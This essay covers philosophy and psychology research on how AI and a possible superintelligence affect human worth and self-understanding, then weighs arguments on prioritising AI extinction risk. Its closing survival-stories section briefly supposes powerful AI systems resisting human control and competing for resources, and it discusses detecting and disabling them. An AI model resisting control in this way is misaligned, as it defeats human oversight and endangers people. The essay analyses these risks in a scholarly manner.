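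History does not clearly show that intelligence and morality go together, even among humans. In a summary of his paper, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were committed Nazis. The scientists who opposed Hitler also had human feelings as well as intelligence, so their example is a poor guide to a machine that might have only intelligence.

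### What is left to do

People who are sure of their worth may still wonder what to do with their time. A retired surgeon matters as much as a working one, but nobody needs her to operate. If machines did everything better, everyone might be in her position, both at work and outside it.

The philosopher John Danaher welcomes part of this in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), because he thinks paid work makes most people worse off. He is more worried about automation outside work, because people also find meaning in contributing to something good or true. When machines cure diseases and make discoveries, people enjoy the results without having had a part in them. People could try to keep up by merging with technology. The International Theological Commission would probably object, since it calls the transhumanist hope of overcoming human limits naive and arrogant. Danaher takes the option seriously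 but prefers a world in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits with little at stake, where they could still develop skill, courage and friendship. Games would still take effort because their rules forbid easier ways of reaching the goal, as golf forbids carrying the ball to the hole by hand.

Bostrom considers a more extreme version in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He supposes that superintelligence goes well and that people live in a "solved world", with mature technology and no serious political problems. Nobody needs to work for a living, and many leisure activities also lose their practical point, because people could become fit without exercising or acquire knowledge without studying. Bostrom thinks that a great deal would remain, including pleasure, beauty and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves challenges, or have purposes that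 come from their traditions and their ties to one another. He thinks purpose would be harder to secure than pleasure, because a purpose seems artificial if people invent it only to have something to do.

Raising a child is a good test of both books. A machine might notice a fever earlier than any parent, never lose its temper and teach reading perfectly. If a father wants only what is best for his daughter's health and education, he has a reason to hand her over to it. But he probably also wants the two of them to know each other. No machine can do that for him, just as nobody else can attend a friend's wedding for him. Bostrom's purposes that come from human ties are of this kind, and the father did not invent his to keep himself busy.

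His purpose gives him no reason to diagnose the fever himself, because he would do it later than the machine and harm her for the sake of his role. Reading to her badly at bedtime does little harm and might be the part of the day they both remember. The hard cases fall in between, such as comforting her after a nightmare. If the machine would do that better, is he comforting her for her sake or for his own? He may reply that she wants her father, but she might come to prefer the machine. The dicasteries would deny that the machine can comfort her better in the full sense, because they hold that no AI application can genuinely feel empathy. But if she cannot tell the difference, it is less clear what she has lost.

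Danaher's account of games fits parenting poorly. Games suit people who have no serious effect on the world because losing a match harms nobody, but a bad upbringing can harm a child. Parents would therefore keep a serious purpose even after losing most of their serious tasks. Someone whose sense of purpose came from discovering a cure would have less left, because a cure works equally well whoever discovers it.

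### Machines that are already here

Some philosophers think the attention to superintelligence is misplaced. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Shannon Vallor argues that today's AI systems already threaten how people understand themselves. She compares them to mirrors because developers train them on records of what people have said and done, and the systems produce images of that past. A mirror can show a face without a second person behind the glass. Vallor fears that people will mistake the image for a mind like their own and then describe themselves in its terms, as slow, error-prone machines for processing information.

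Once people accept that description, they are bound to do badly in the comparison. A person who thinks of a conversation as an exchange of information will find that a chatbot replies faster and never gets bored. Vallor objects to the description itself because it leaves out caring for one another, taking responsibility and deciding to become a different person. The dicasteries similarly warn that treating human intelligence and AI as too close to equivalent can lead people to value each other for the work they can perform.

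If Vallor is right, today's AI is leading people to believe that their worth lies in their output, which is the one account of worth that superintelligence would clearly refute. Someone who rests her worth on love or moral reason has little to fear from a faster thinker, but she becomes vulnerable if a decade with chatbots teaches her to rate herself by output. This could happen even if nobody ever builds a superintelligence. Vallor's case is an interpretation of how people talk about AI, though, and does not measure how many of them have come to think less of themselves. Some may instead come to value whatever machines seem to lack.

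Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of technology, argues in *AI is an existential threat, just not the way you think* (2023) that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity but may wear away abilities that are important to being human. He uses "existential" more loosely than writers on existential risk do. His main example is judgement. People get better with practice at deciding whom to hire, who should receive a loan and what to watch, and they will get worse if they leave these decisions to algorithms. He makes similar points about chance encounters, which recommendation systems reduce, and about critical thinking, which students may not learn if a chatbot writes their essays.

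People can lose practice at judging even when the algorithm is no better than they are. A manager who accepts a mediocre program's ranking of job applicants to save an afternoon gets no more practice than one who uses a brilliant program. People have always given up some skills and gained others, and few regret that they can no longer calculate square roots by hand. But judgement is harder to give up, because people need it to decide when to trust a machine. Even the docile superintelligence that Good hoped for would have to explain its proposals to somebody, and a person who had rarely judged anything would struggle to assess them.

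Losing this practice would not reduce anyone's worth on most of the accounts above, but it would make people less able to run their own lives. A father who asks a chatbot how to settle every quarrel between his children may get sensible advice each time, but after some years he may no longer trust himself to settle one alone.

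## Experiments on how AI changes people's idea of being human

Vallor fears that people who spend their days with AI will come to see themselves as inferior machines, but she does not measure whether this is happening. Psychologists have studied a related question, whether a brief encounter with AI changes what people think makes someone human, or how human other people seem to them. It does, mostly by modest amounts, but the direction of the change differs between experiments.

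### Which traits people call essential

When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the news kept bringing up what AI still could not do. According to social identity theory, people define their own group by contrast with other groups. Santoro and Monin suspected that AI had become such a group and that people were changing their idea of being human to stay different from it.

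They tested this in five studies, published in 2023, with 5,111 participants in all. As Simmons (2023) explains in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, they first sorted 20 human attributes into two groups of ten: those "shared" with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognizing faces, and those "distinctive" to humans, such as humour, morality, love and relationships. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans as more capable on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones. The sorting therefore reflects people's beliefs about AI, not necessarily its actual abilities.

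For the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Contrary to Santoro and Monin's prediction, they did not rate logic and the other shared attributes as less essential. In a further experiment, merely mentioning AI's advances produced the effect.

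These participants put more weight on love and relationships, as some philosophical accounts of human worth already do, but they still thought reason was part of being human. They may not have been defending their pride, because someone who takes "essential to being human" to mean "what sets humans apart" has a good reason to emphasize other things after learning that machines can use logic.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made chatbots familiar. They wonder whether people who now use chatbots routinely still feel threatened by them. The list may also be out of date, because someone who jokes with a chatbot every day might no longer consider humour distinctively human.

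*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the reverse in China. The paper studies agency, the capacity to think and act, which includes planning and communication. In the first experiment, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. Everyone then rated seven such abilities on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 among those who read that robots had remarkable agency, 5.20 among those who read that robots had little, and 5.01 among those who read nothing.

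Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.3, a random member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a random member of the other about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, *d* was 0.59 between people who read about capable robots and those who read about limited ones, and 0.46 between people who read about capable robots and those who read nothing.

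In a second experiment, with 350 people, ratings of agency fell by a similar amount, but ratings of abilities such as having emotions did not change and were above 6 in both groups. In a third, with 330 people, Xu and colleagues told half the participants that robots' behaviour was enough to show humanlike agency, and the other half that the mechanisms behind it were fundamentally different from those in humans. The first group felt more strongly that the line between humans and machines was blurring, and rated agency slightly lower, at 4.63 against 4.84.

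Santoro and Monin found that distinctively human traits gained importance while traits shared with AI held steady. Xu and colleagues instead found that a shared trait lost importance and feelings did not change. They suggest that people had long seen traits such as computation as shared, so news about AI could not lower their importance much further. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Santoro and Monin's list also included logic and communication. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. Someone who has just read that robots plan very well could rate planning as more essential for robots without thinking that it matters any less to people. In both sets of studies, though, feelings and relationships became more important relative to thinking.

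### The same picture with a different label

Many people also regard artistic creativity as uniquely human. For *Defending humankind*, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023) ran four experiments with 1,708 participants, labelling the same artwork as made by either a person or an AI. People liked it less with the AI label. They thought it less creative and so felt less awe, and both effects were stronger among those who believed only humans can be creative.

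Other researchers have found similar results. *Assessing Emotion and Sensitivity of AI Artwork* reports an experiment with 249 people, who felt less emotion when they thought the artist was an AI (*d* = 0.35) and attributed less sensitivity to the artist (*d* = 0.68). PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij, who combined nearly 200 effect sizes and found that labelling art as AI-made affects even how people perceive its colour and brightness.

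Millet and colleagues think that people downgrade AI art to protect a shaken belief in human uniqueness, which is the kind of wounded pride Turing expected. There is a simpler explanation. Anyone who already believes only humans can create should conclude that a machine's picture is not creative, whether or not the picture threatens them.

Two experiments on music, with 50 and 372 participants, offer some evidence of threat. The review *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reports that listeners who believed an AI had composed a piece enjoyed it less and showed less activity in the part of the nervous system that calms the body. The effects were again stronger in people who saw creativity as uniquely human. According to the review, the bodily response may not generalize beyond those pieces and listeners.

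An AI label can also benefit human artists, because a human's work can seem more creative beside a machine's. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* compared how people rated a painting labeled as human-made when it was paired with one labeled as AI-made and when both were labeled as human-made. Research on how people see one another has found a similar contrast.

### Seeing other people as less human

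Santoro and Monin's participants valued love and humour more after reading about AI. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that machines can make people think less highly of other people. The two findings are compatible, because a person can consider love essential to being human and still think that strangers feel little of it.

Kim and McGill's explanation is that people judge by comparison, and that the effect depends on how extreme the comparison is. People who compare themselves with Michael Jordan feel less athletic, but those who compare themselves with a more moderate example, such as a former racing driver, feel more athletic because they are similar enough to him to group themselves with him. Likewise, if a machine seems to have feelings, people may group it with humans. Their opinion of the machine then rises, but their opinion of humans falls towards it,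 because they still think the machine has less of a mind than a person. Kim and McGill call this "assimilation-induced dehumanization".

In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind (*d* = 0.51). They were also more supportive of replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking their movements with wristbands (*d* = 0.38 for the three together). They still rated the robot's capacity for feeling at only 1.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a slight impression of an inner life seems to have been enough to produce the effect.

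In a later experiment, 280 people made a real choice. Half first read that AI had become astonishingly good at understanding and responding to emotions, and half read that it still could not really feel. On a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human), the first group rated AI at 41 and the average person at 78, while the second group rated them at 27 and 83. Everyone then read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose whether to receive an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. About 65% of the first group and 52% of the second chose the Amazon card.

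The gap in gift-card choices was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), and preference for a shop is a rather indirect measure of cruelty. Researchers also disagree about whether studies of dehumanization actually measure dislike. *Dehumanization after all* describes seven experiments in which Enock and colleagues balanced pleasant and unpleasant traits. Participants gave rival groups more of the unpleasant traits but did not see them as less human. Kim and McGill's questionnaire includes unflattering descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot", so some participants may have thought worse of people without seeing them as less human. Their first experiment is some evidence against this, because watching the robot dance did not change viewers' general attitude towards humans.

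### When the machine is superhuman

In the experiment most relevant to superintelligence, Kim and McGill again showed participants, 451 in total, a robot either dancing or doing parkour. They told half the viewers that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-ray and thermal images. They then asked everyone about humans in general, using a seven-point scale on which higher scores mean that people saw humans as less human.

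| What the robot could do | Dancing | Parkour | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 | 0.32 |
| Superhuman vision as well | 2.83 | 3.16 | −0.37 |

The dancing robot again made people seem less human when it had ordinary abilities, but it made them seem more human when it had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill think the extra senses made the robot look like a different kind of thing, so viewers contrasted people with it. The result also counts against the idea that people seem less human merely because a machine outdoes them, since the robot with superhuman vision should then have made them seem least human.

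If people reacted to superhuman intellect as these viewers reacted to X-ray vision, a superintelligence would make other people seem more human. The machines that come before it, which are sociable and roughly comparable to people, would make people seem less human.

Intellect, however, probably would not work the same way. Many people consider thinking, unlike seeing X-rays, part of being human, so they might regard a machine that thinks far better as an improved person rather than a different kind of thing. A superintelligence could also hide the difference. If it talked to a lonely man every evening about his divorce, he might notice its sympathy much more than its intelligence.

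Kim and McGill tested intellect separately, but not at a superhuman level. In an experiment with 651 people, some read about a program that gives therapy and responds to subtle emotions, others about a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, and the rest about one that summarizes questionnaires. The therapy program made people seem slightly less human than the questionnaire program did (*d* = 0.21), but the diagnosis program made no significant difference. A machine with great intellect but no emotional skills might therefore not change how people see one another, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes social skills.

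The reversal also illustrates why such ratings cannot show what people should believe. A paragraph about a robot's eyesight changed readers' ratings of how human other people are, although it contained no information about people.

### Autonomy and threat

Złotowski and colleagues asked in 2017 whether robots threaten people's identity as well as their jobs and safety. According to the summary in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), people saw a robot as a greater threat to human uniqueness, identity, safety and resources when researchers described it as autonomous, and they gave more support to halting robotics research. Kim and McGill later adapted statements from the 2017 study, including "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence", and found that the sense of threat did not explain their own results. Feeling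 threatened by a machine and seeing other people as less human therefore seem to be separate reactions.

Pauketat and colleagues then compared autonomy with sentience, the capacity to feel. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, they described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Sentience did more to make people attribute a mind to AI and care about how it is treated, but autonomy did more to make AI seem threatening. This fits the earlier argument that people can bear losing rank more easily than losing control. But the threat people reported was not only to their identity, and a person can fear an independent machine while feeling fully secure about their own worth.

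De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, studied reactions to hypothetical robots that match humans exactly in appearance and mind. In the first of six experiments, 204 people saw photographs of humans, but some read that the photograph showed an advanced robot. People expected to feel less comfortable with the supposed robot. In a later experiment, participants felt more comfortable if they read that such robots could be conscious, but they still worried about human distinctiveness.

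The last experiment suggests that people may sometimes deny that machines have minds because it is convenient, rather than out of pride. When De Freitas and colleagues described the robots as workers in hazardous places, participants became less willing to believe that the robots could understand being harmed. Similarly, people rate kangaroos as less able to suffer when the animals are labeled as food.

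These robots equalled humans but did not surpass them. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, used descriptions closer to superintelligence. In their pilot study with 331 people in the United Kingdom, AI was described as either going to exceed human abilities or never going to match them. But they studied whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral, not how people see themselves. A better test would be to describe a superintelligence to one group and today's AI to another, then ask both groups what makes people human and what gives them worth.

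### Five minutes and five years

Most of these participants answered online surveys soon after reading a short text or watching a short video. Kim and McGill, De Freitas and colleagues, and Myers and Everett all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its users may be more familiar with technology than most people. Xu and colleagues warn that their results, all from Chinese participants, may not hold in other cultures.

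Evidence about longer exposure is mostly correlational. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (2025) analysed a 2017 survey of 27,901 Europeans and found that those who felt more threatened by robots scored lower on a measure of donating. Feeling threatened may have made them less generous, but people with insecure jobs might also fear robots more and have less to give. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* links experience of AI to a stronger sense of belonging to humanity. This would fit social identity theory, but the link does not show which came first.

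According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, little is known about how prolonged use of AI changes people's views of one another. Santoro and Monin think people may get used to advances in AI and stop adjusting their idea of being human. If Vallor is right, small changes could instead build up. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including some who use a chatbot for company and some who use one only for spreadsheets.

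## The case for ranking extinction first, and the case against

People who disagree about how superintelligence would affect human self-understanding can still agree that it must not kill everyone. Whether to prioritize preventing extinction over repairing the harms AI already does is partly a question of how to spend limited money and effort. The usual case for putting extinction first rests on a comparison of expected losses.

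### The expected-loss argument

The argument has four steps:

1. When people cannot prevent every harm, they should spend their effort where it reduces expected loss the most.
2. Extinction would kill everyone, which today means about eight billion people.
3. Effort can lower the probability that AI causes extinction.
4. It can lower that probability by enough to outweigh the good that the same effort would do for people whom AI harms now.

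Conclusion: people should work on preventing extinction first.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government could spend a sum of money to lower the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, from 5% to 4.99%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction of one in 10,000 would save 800,000 expected lives. If the same money lowered the probability by only one in a million, it would save 8,000 expected lives.

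The government could instead repair software that wrongly accuses people of welfare fraud. Suppose the repair is certain to spare two million people a false accusation. To compare the two options, the government has to decide how many false accusations are as bad as one death. If it settles on 100, the repair is worth as much as saving 20,000 lives.

| Reduction in the probability of extinction | Expected lives saved | Compared with the repair |
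|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 40 times as good |
| 1 in 400,000 | 20,000 | Equally good |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | Less than half as good |

Extinction would kill eight billion people in every row. The rows differ only in the effect of the money, and that is enough to reverse the ranking. The starting probability doesn't matter, because cutting the risk from 50% to 49.99% saves as many expected lives as cutting it from 0.02% to 0.01%. A high probability may make reductions easier to find, since there is more risk to remove. But if extinction were certain and unpreventable, there would be no reason to spend money trying to prevent it.

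The ranking therefore depends on the fourth step, the hardest to support. Current AI systems provide some indirect evidence about how dangerous later ones might be, but not about how much a given research grant would reduce the danger. A grant might even increase it, for example if safety research made AI more useful and so attracted more investment. The ranking also depends on how many false accusations are as bad as one death, though less than one might expect. If the number were ten, the repair would be worth 200,000 lives, which is still less than the value of a reduction of one in 10,000.

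### Counting people who do not exist yet

The table counts only people who are alive now. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The second would kill only slightly more people, but he thought it would be many times worse, partly because it would also prevent all the lives that would have followed.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argues that very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the reachable universe, so every year of delay loses the good lives that people would have lived in that year. He still thinks utilitarians should aim to make development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible, because it matters much more that this future happens at all than that it happens soon. If the future would last a billion years and every year were equally good, a year's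 delay would lose a billionth of its value. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth a thousand years of delay.

Counting future people also changes the comparison with the welfare software. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity survives, again an invented number. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million expected lives instead of 8,000. Even a reduction of one in a billion would save 100,000, five times as many as the repair is worth. Preventing extinction now ranks first unless the money barely reduces the risk at all.

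Some people reject this calculation because they think nobody is worse off if a happy person is never born. They can still regard extinction as terrible for the eight billion people it would kill, but for them the relevant numbers are the ones in the table.

### The charge of fanaticism

If the number of future lives is large enough, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them outweighs certain help for millions of people. Bostrom accepted a conclusion of this kind in a 2013 paper, calculating that a tiny reduction in existential risk could be worth many times as much as a billion human lives. Critics call this view fanaticism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that discussions of existential risk often include a version of it.

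The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson explains fanaticism with a choice between two charities. The second charity's project is probably physically impossible, and even its staff would admit it is very unlikely to succeed. But success would be so valuable that the project has a very high expected value. A fanatic would give to this charity even if the first were certain to do good.

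Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, admits that this choice seems fanatical, but argues that avoiding it leads to worse problems. One is that people would have to refuse trades that look very attractive. Suppose a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain, and someone offers her a 90% chance of saving a million instead, then an 81% chance of saving a billion. Each trade cuts her chance of success by a tenth and multiplies the number of lives by a thousand. After 132 trades, she has less than one chance in a million of saving anyone. To avoid this, she must refuse at least one trade, although every trade is as good as the first.

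She could instead ignore very small probabilities, as the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019. But if she ignored chances below one in a million, a chance of one in 999,999 would count in full and a chance of one in 1,000,001 would count for nothing. Wilkinson considers such sensitivity to tiny differences absurd.

On a third approach, each extra life adds less value the more lives there have already been. The value of the donor's long shot would then depend on how many people had lived good lives in ancient Egypt, whom her donation cannot affect, so she would have to learn about ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Wilkinson adds that the donor may sometimes know that she would prefer the long shot if she learned more, yet not prefer it now. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson later defended the argument from Egypt against two other philosophers' objections.

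Wilkinson makes a good case that any general rule against fanaticism has strange consequences, but fanaticism has strange consequences too. If a stranger told the donor that giving him her wallet would save a trillion people in another universe, she could not be completely certain that he was lying. Under fanaticism, even a tiny chance that he was telling the truth could oblige her to hand it over, provided he claimed it would save enough people.

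Very small probabilities also make it hard to know whether a donation helps. A donation with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction may have a similar chance of causing it, perhaps by training someone who later builds a more dangerous system. A fanatic can reply that the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that with so much at stake even a slight difference matters. That may be true, but the donor cannot find out which chance is greater.

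The charge of fanaticism does not apply to everyone who ranks extinction first. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that a large research programme could reduce this to 4.9%, can argue for her ranking without appealing to future people or tiny probabilities. Her own $100 donation would have a tiny effect, but so does a single vote, and few people think voting is fanatical. The charge is much stronger against someone who thinks extinction by AI is almost impossible but still ranks it first because so many people could live in the future.

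### If every century is equally dangerous

Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100, and the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the same period at one in six. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that such high estimates can weaken the case for working to prevent extinction, even though they seem to strengthen it. He doesn't object to using expected value or to counting future people, so his argument is aimed at readers who accept both.

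He starts with a simple model from Ord. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Humanity survives this century with a probability of 1 − *r*, and survives both this century and the next with a probability of (1 − *r*)². The expected value of the future is therefore:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

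At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*. At 1%, it is worth 99*v*.

Now suppose that someone removes this century's risk completely but cannot affect later centuries. Humanity is then certain to survive this century, so every term loses one factor of (1 − *r*):

*v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

Removing this century's risk adds exactly *v*, one century's worth of value, whatever *r* is. When *r* is 20%, the value of the future rises from 4*v* to 5*v*, and when *r* is 1%, it rises from 99*v* to 100*v*. Two effects cancel in this model. A higher risk gives people more danger to remove, but it also leaves them less future to save, because humanity will probably die out in some later century anyway.

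Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk adds *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century, whether it starts at 20% or 2%. If people instead reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the same reduction is worth a hundred times more at a risk of 0.2% than at 20%, so a more pessimistic estimate of the risk makes the work less valuable.

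In the earlier example, counting 100 trillion future people multiplied the expected lives saved by 12,500. Thorstad's model multiplies them by only five if a century is worth eight billion lives and the risk is 20%. Reducing the risk by one in a million would then be worth 40,000 lives, twice as much as repairing the welfare software. Extinction could therefore come first in this model too, but a programme that reduced the risk by less than half as much would rank below the repair.

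Thorstad also considers whether later centuries might be more valuable than this one, with more people living better lives. Even if value grew with the square of time, so that the tenth century from now was worth 100 times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth only 4.5*v*. Someone who thought the risk was only 0.2% would value the same proportional cut at almost 50,000*v*. Being able to reduce the risk in every century at once doesn't help the pessimist much either. Permanently cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth five-ninths of *v*.

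### If the danger passes

Pessimists can reply that the risk will not stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was living through a "time of perils", in which its technology had outgrown its wisdom. If people survive this period and the risk then falls sharply, preventing extinction this century could preserve a very long future.

Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the danger eventually passes. The answers, in multiples of *v*, depend on how long the dangerous period lasts and how much risk remains afterwards:

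| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The cut in risk is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving 50 centuries, so a safe period after that adds almost nothing to the value of the cut. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, he should do everything he can to survive it. If it lasts a year, he will almost certainly die whatever he does, and should try to enjoy the time he has.

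A commenter on Thorstad's online post *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objects that even a risk of 0.01% per century is not very low, because it would leave humanity practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which the commenter finds absurd. The arithmetic is right, but it is not a reason to expect a lower risk. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and growth to see when reducing existential risk should be a global priority.

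Pessimists must still explain why the risk would fall so far. Ord hopes humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would care about at most 20 times as many people as those countries do. That would make safety more important to governments, but not nearly enough to reduce the risk that far. The economic writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expects richer societies to spend more on safety, because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but points out that the dangers pessimists fear most come from technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could push one towards it.

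Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. A superintelligence that people could control might manage the other risks for them. The danger would then center on the first such machine, much as Good assumed when he called it the last invention people need to make. If so, the dangerous period might last only decades, and Thorstad's table would support putting this century first. But the same machine might invent new weapons, or help people build a successor they cannot control.

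Even if the danger never passes, Thorstad's objection affects only the value of the distant future. Eight billion people are alive now, and an AI that killed them would harm them just as much whether or not humanity would otherwise have had a long future.

### Duties to people whom AI harms now

If an agency stops a man's benefits because software wrongly accused him of fraud, it owes him the money. It can't refuse to pay on the grounds that a laboratory would do more expected good with the money, just as a debtor can't give what he owes to a better cause. A duty of justice can therefore come first even when the harm it addresses is much smaller.

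Such claims are often hard to enforce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person with a claim over digital technology must identify the responsible legal entity, prove what it did and perhaps what it intended, and find a court that will hear the case and then enforce its decision. A state that lets people use such software arguably owes them an easier way to complain.

This duty falls on whoever did the wrong or was responsible for preventing it. A company that sells biased software has to repair it, but a charity that had no part in this may owe the victims no more than it owes anyone else. The objection is therefore a stronger guide for governments and AI companies than for private donors.

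A related objection is that present victims are identifiable. People will spend much more to rescue one trapped miner than to install roof supports that would save several unknown miners later. That looks like a mistake, since the unknown miners will also have names and families when the roof falls.

Some philosophers defend putting present harms ahead of small reductions in extinction risk by comparing people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. A woman who will lose her home after a false accusation has a strong complaint if the government doesn't help her. If it helps her instead of lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million, each of the eight billion people alive has only a very weak complaint. But this reasoning can excuse too much. If a factory exposed a million people to a one-in-a-thousand chance of fatal cancer, each would have a fairly weak complaint beforehand,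 even though about a thousand would die.

Who chose the risk also matters. A mountaineer accepts the danger of falling, but a job applicant does not usually choose to have software assess her, and the employer saves money while the software's mistakes harm her. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, AlgorithmWatch complains that people who praise AI as a saviour and people who fear it as an existential threat both neglect responsibility. The group says it also takes long-term risks seriously.

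A company that built a dangerous superintelligence would expose everyone on Earth to a risk that hardly any of them had accepted, while its owners stood to gain most of the profit. Anyone who objects to hiring software on these grounds should object at least as strongly to the superintelligence, so consent is not a reason to put present harms first.

### Probabilities nobody can measure

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. An estimate that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction is therefore a judgement, however careful. *AI going rogue* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the unstated assumptions behind claims about existential risk from AI, and this kind of uncertainty is one of its themes.

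The uncertainty can make the expected-loss argument useless as a guide. Suppose reasonable people think the government's money could lower the probability of extinction by from one in ten million to one in 10,000. The money would then save between 800 and 800,000 expected lives. Repairing the welfare software is worth 20,000, so the ranking depends on which estimate the government picks.

The government could use its best guess, but someone else's guess might be just as reasonable. It could instead try to avoid the worst possible outcome, which would put extinction first however unlikely it was. That rule would be hard to follow, because extinction is a conceivable result of many choices. Delaying AI might prevent a dangerous machine, but it might also delay a vaccine against a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. If the government wanted to be sure of doing some good, it would repair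 the software. Each rule has some merit, and no further fact about AI would determine which one to use.

### Survival stories

Some critics think the lack of evidence is a reason to dismiss the danger. The philosopher Price (2023) quotes a Washington Post article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reply that confidence in survival also rests on speculation about the future. They start with a short argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say how one of these claims could be false. They describe four ways, and a difficulty for each:

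- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has improved quickly, and companies are devoting a great deal of money and talent to improving it further.
- Humanity bans the research. But the whole world would have to agree, although each country and company would benefit from continuing.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. But they may compete with people for scarce resources, and may resist people's plans to control them.
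- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. But as the systems become more powerful, the safeguards must become almost perfect.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 6.25%. It falls to one in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance, and rises to about 66% if each has a 10% chance. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties make 90% too optimistic, and conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5%.

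Dung points out that this method reverses the usual one, which asks what someone must assume to conclude that AI will cause a catastrophe. Vredenburgh describes the new method as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways humanity could survive. A consistent person should get the same probability from both methods, because the chances of survival and destruction add up to 100%. The new method has the advantage of making optimists state their assumptions too.

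The resulting percentages deserve less confidence. Adding a fifth way to survive, again with a 50% chance, would halve the estimate from 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such additions but doubt that they would justify strong optimism. They also consider a period of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. A 6.25% risk spread evenly over 3,000 years is only about 0.2% per century, so multiplying their figure by the eight billion people alive today would overstate the expected deaths among them.

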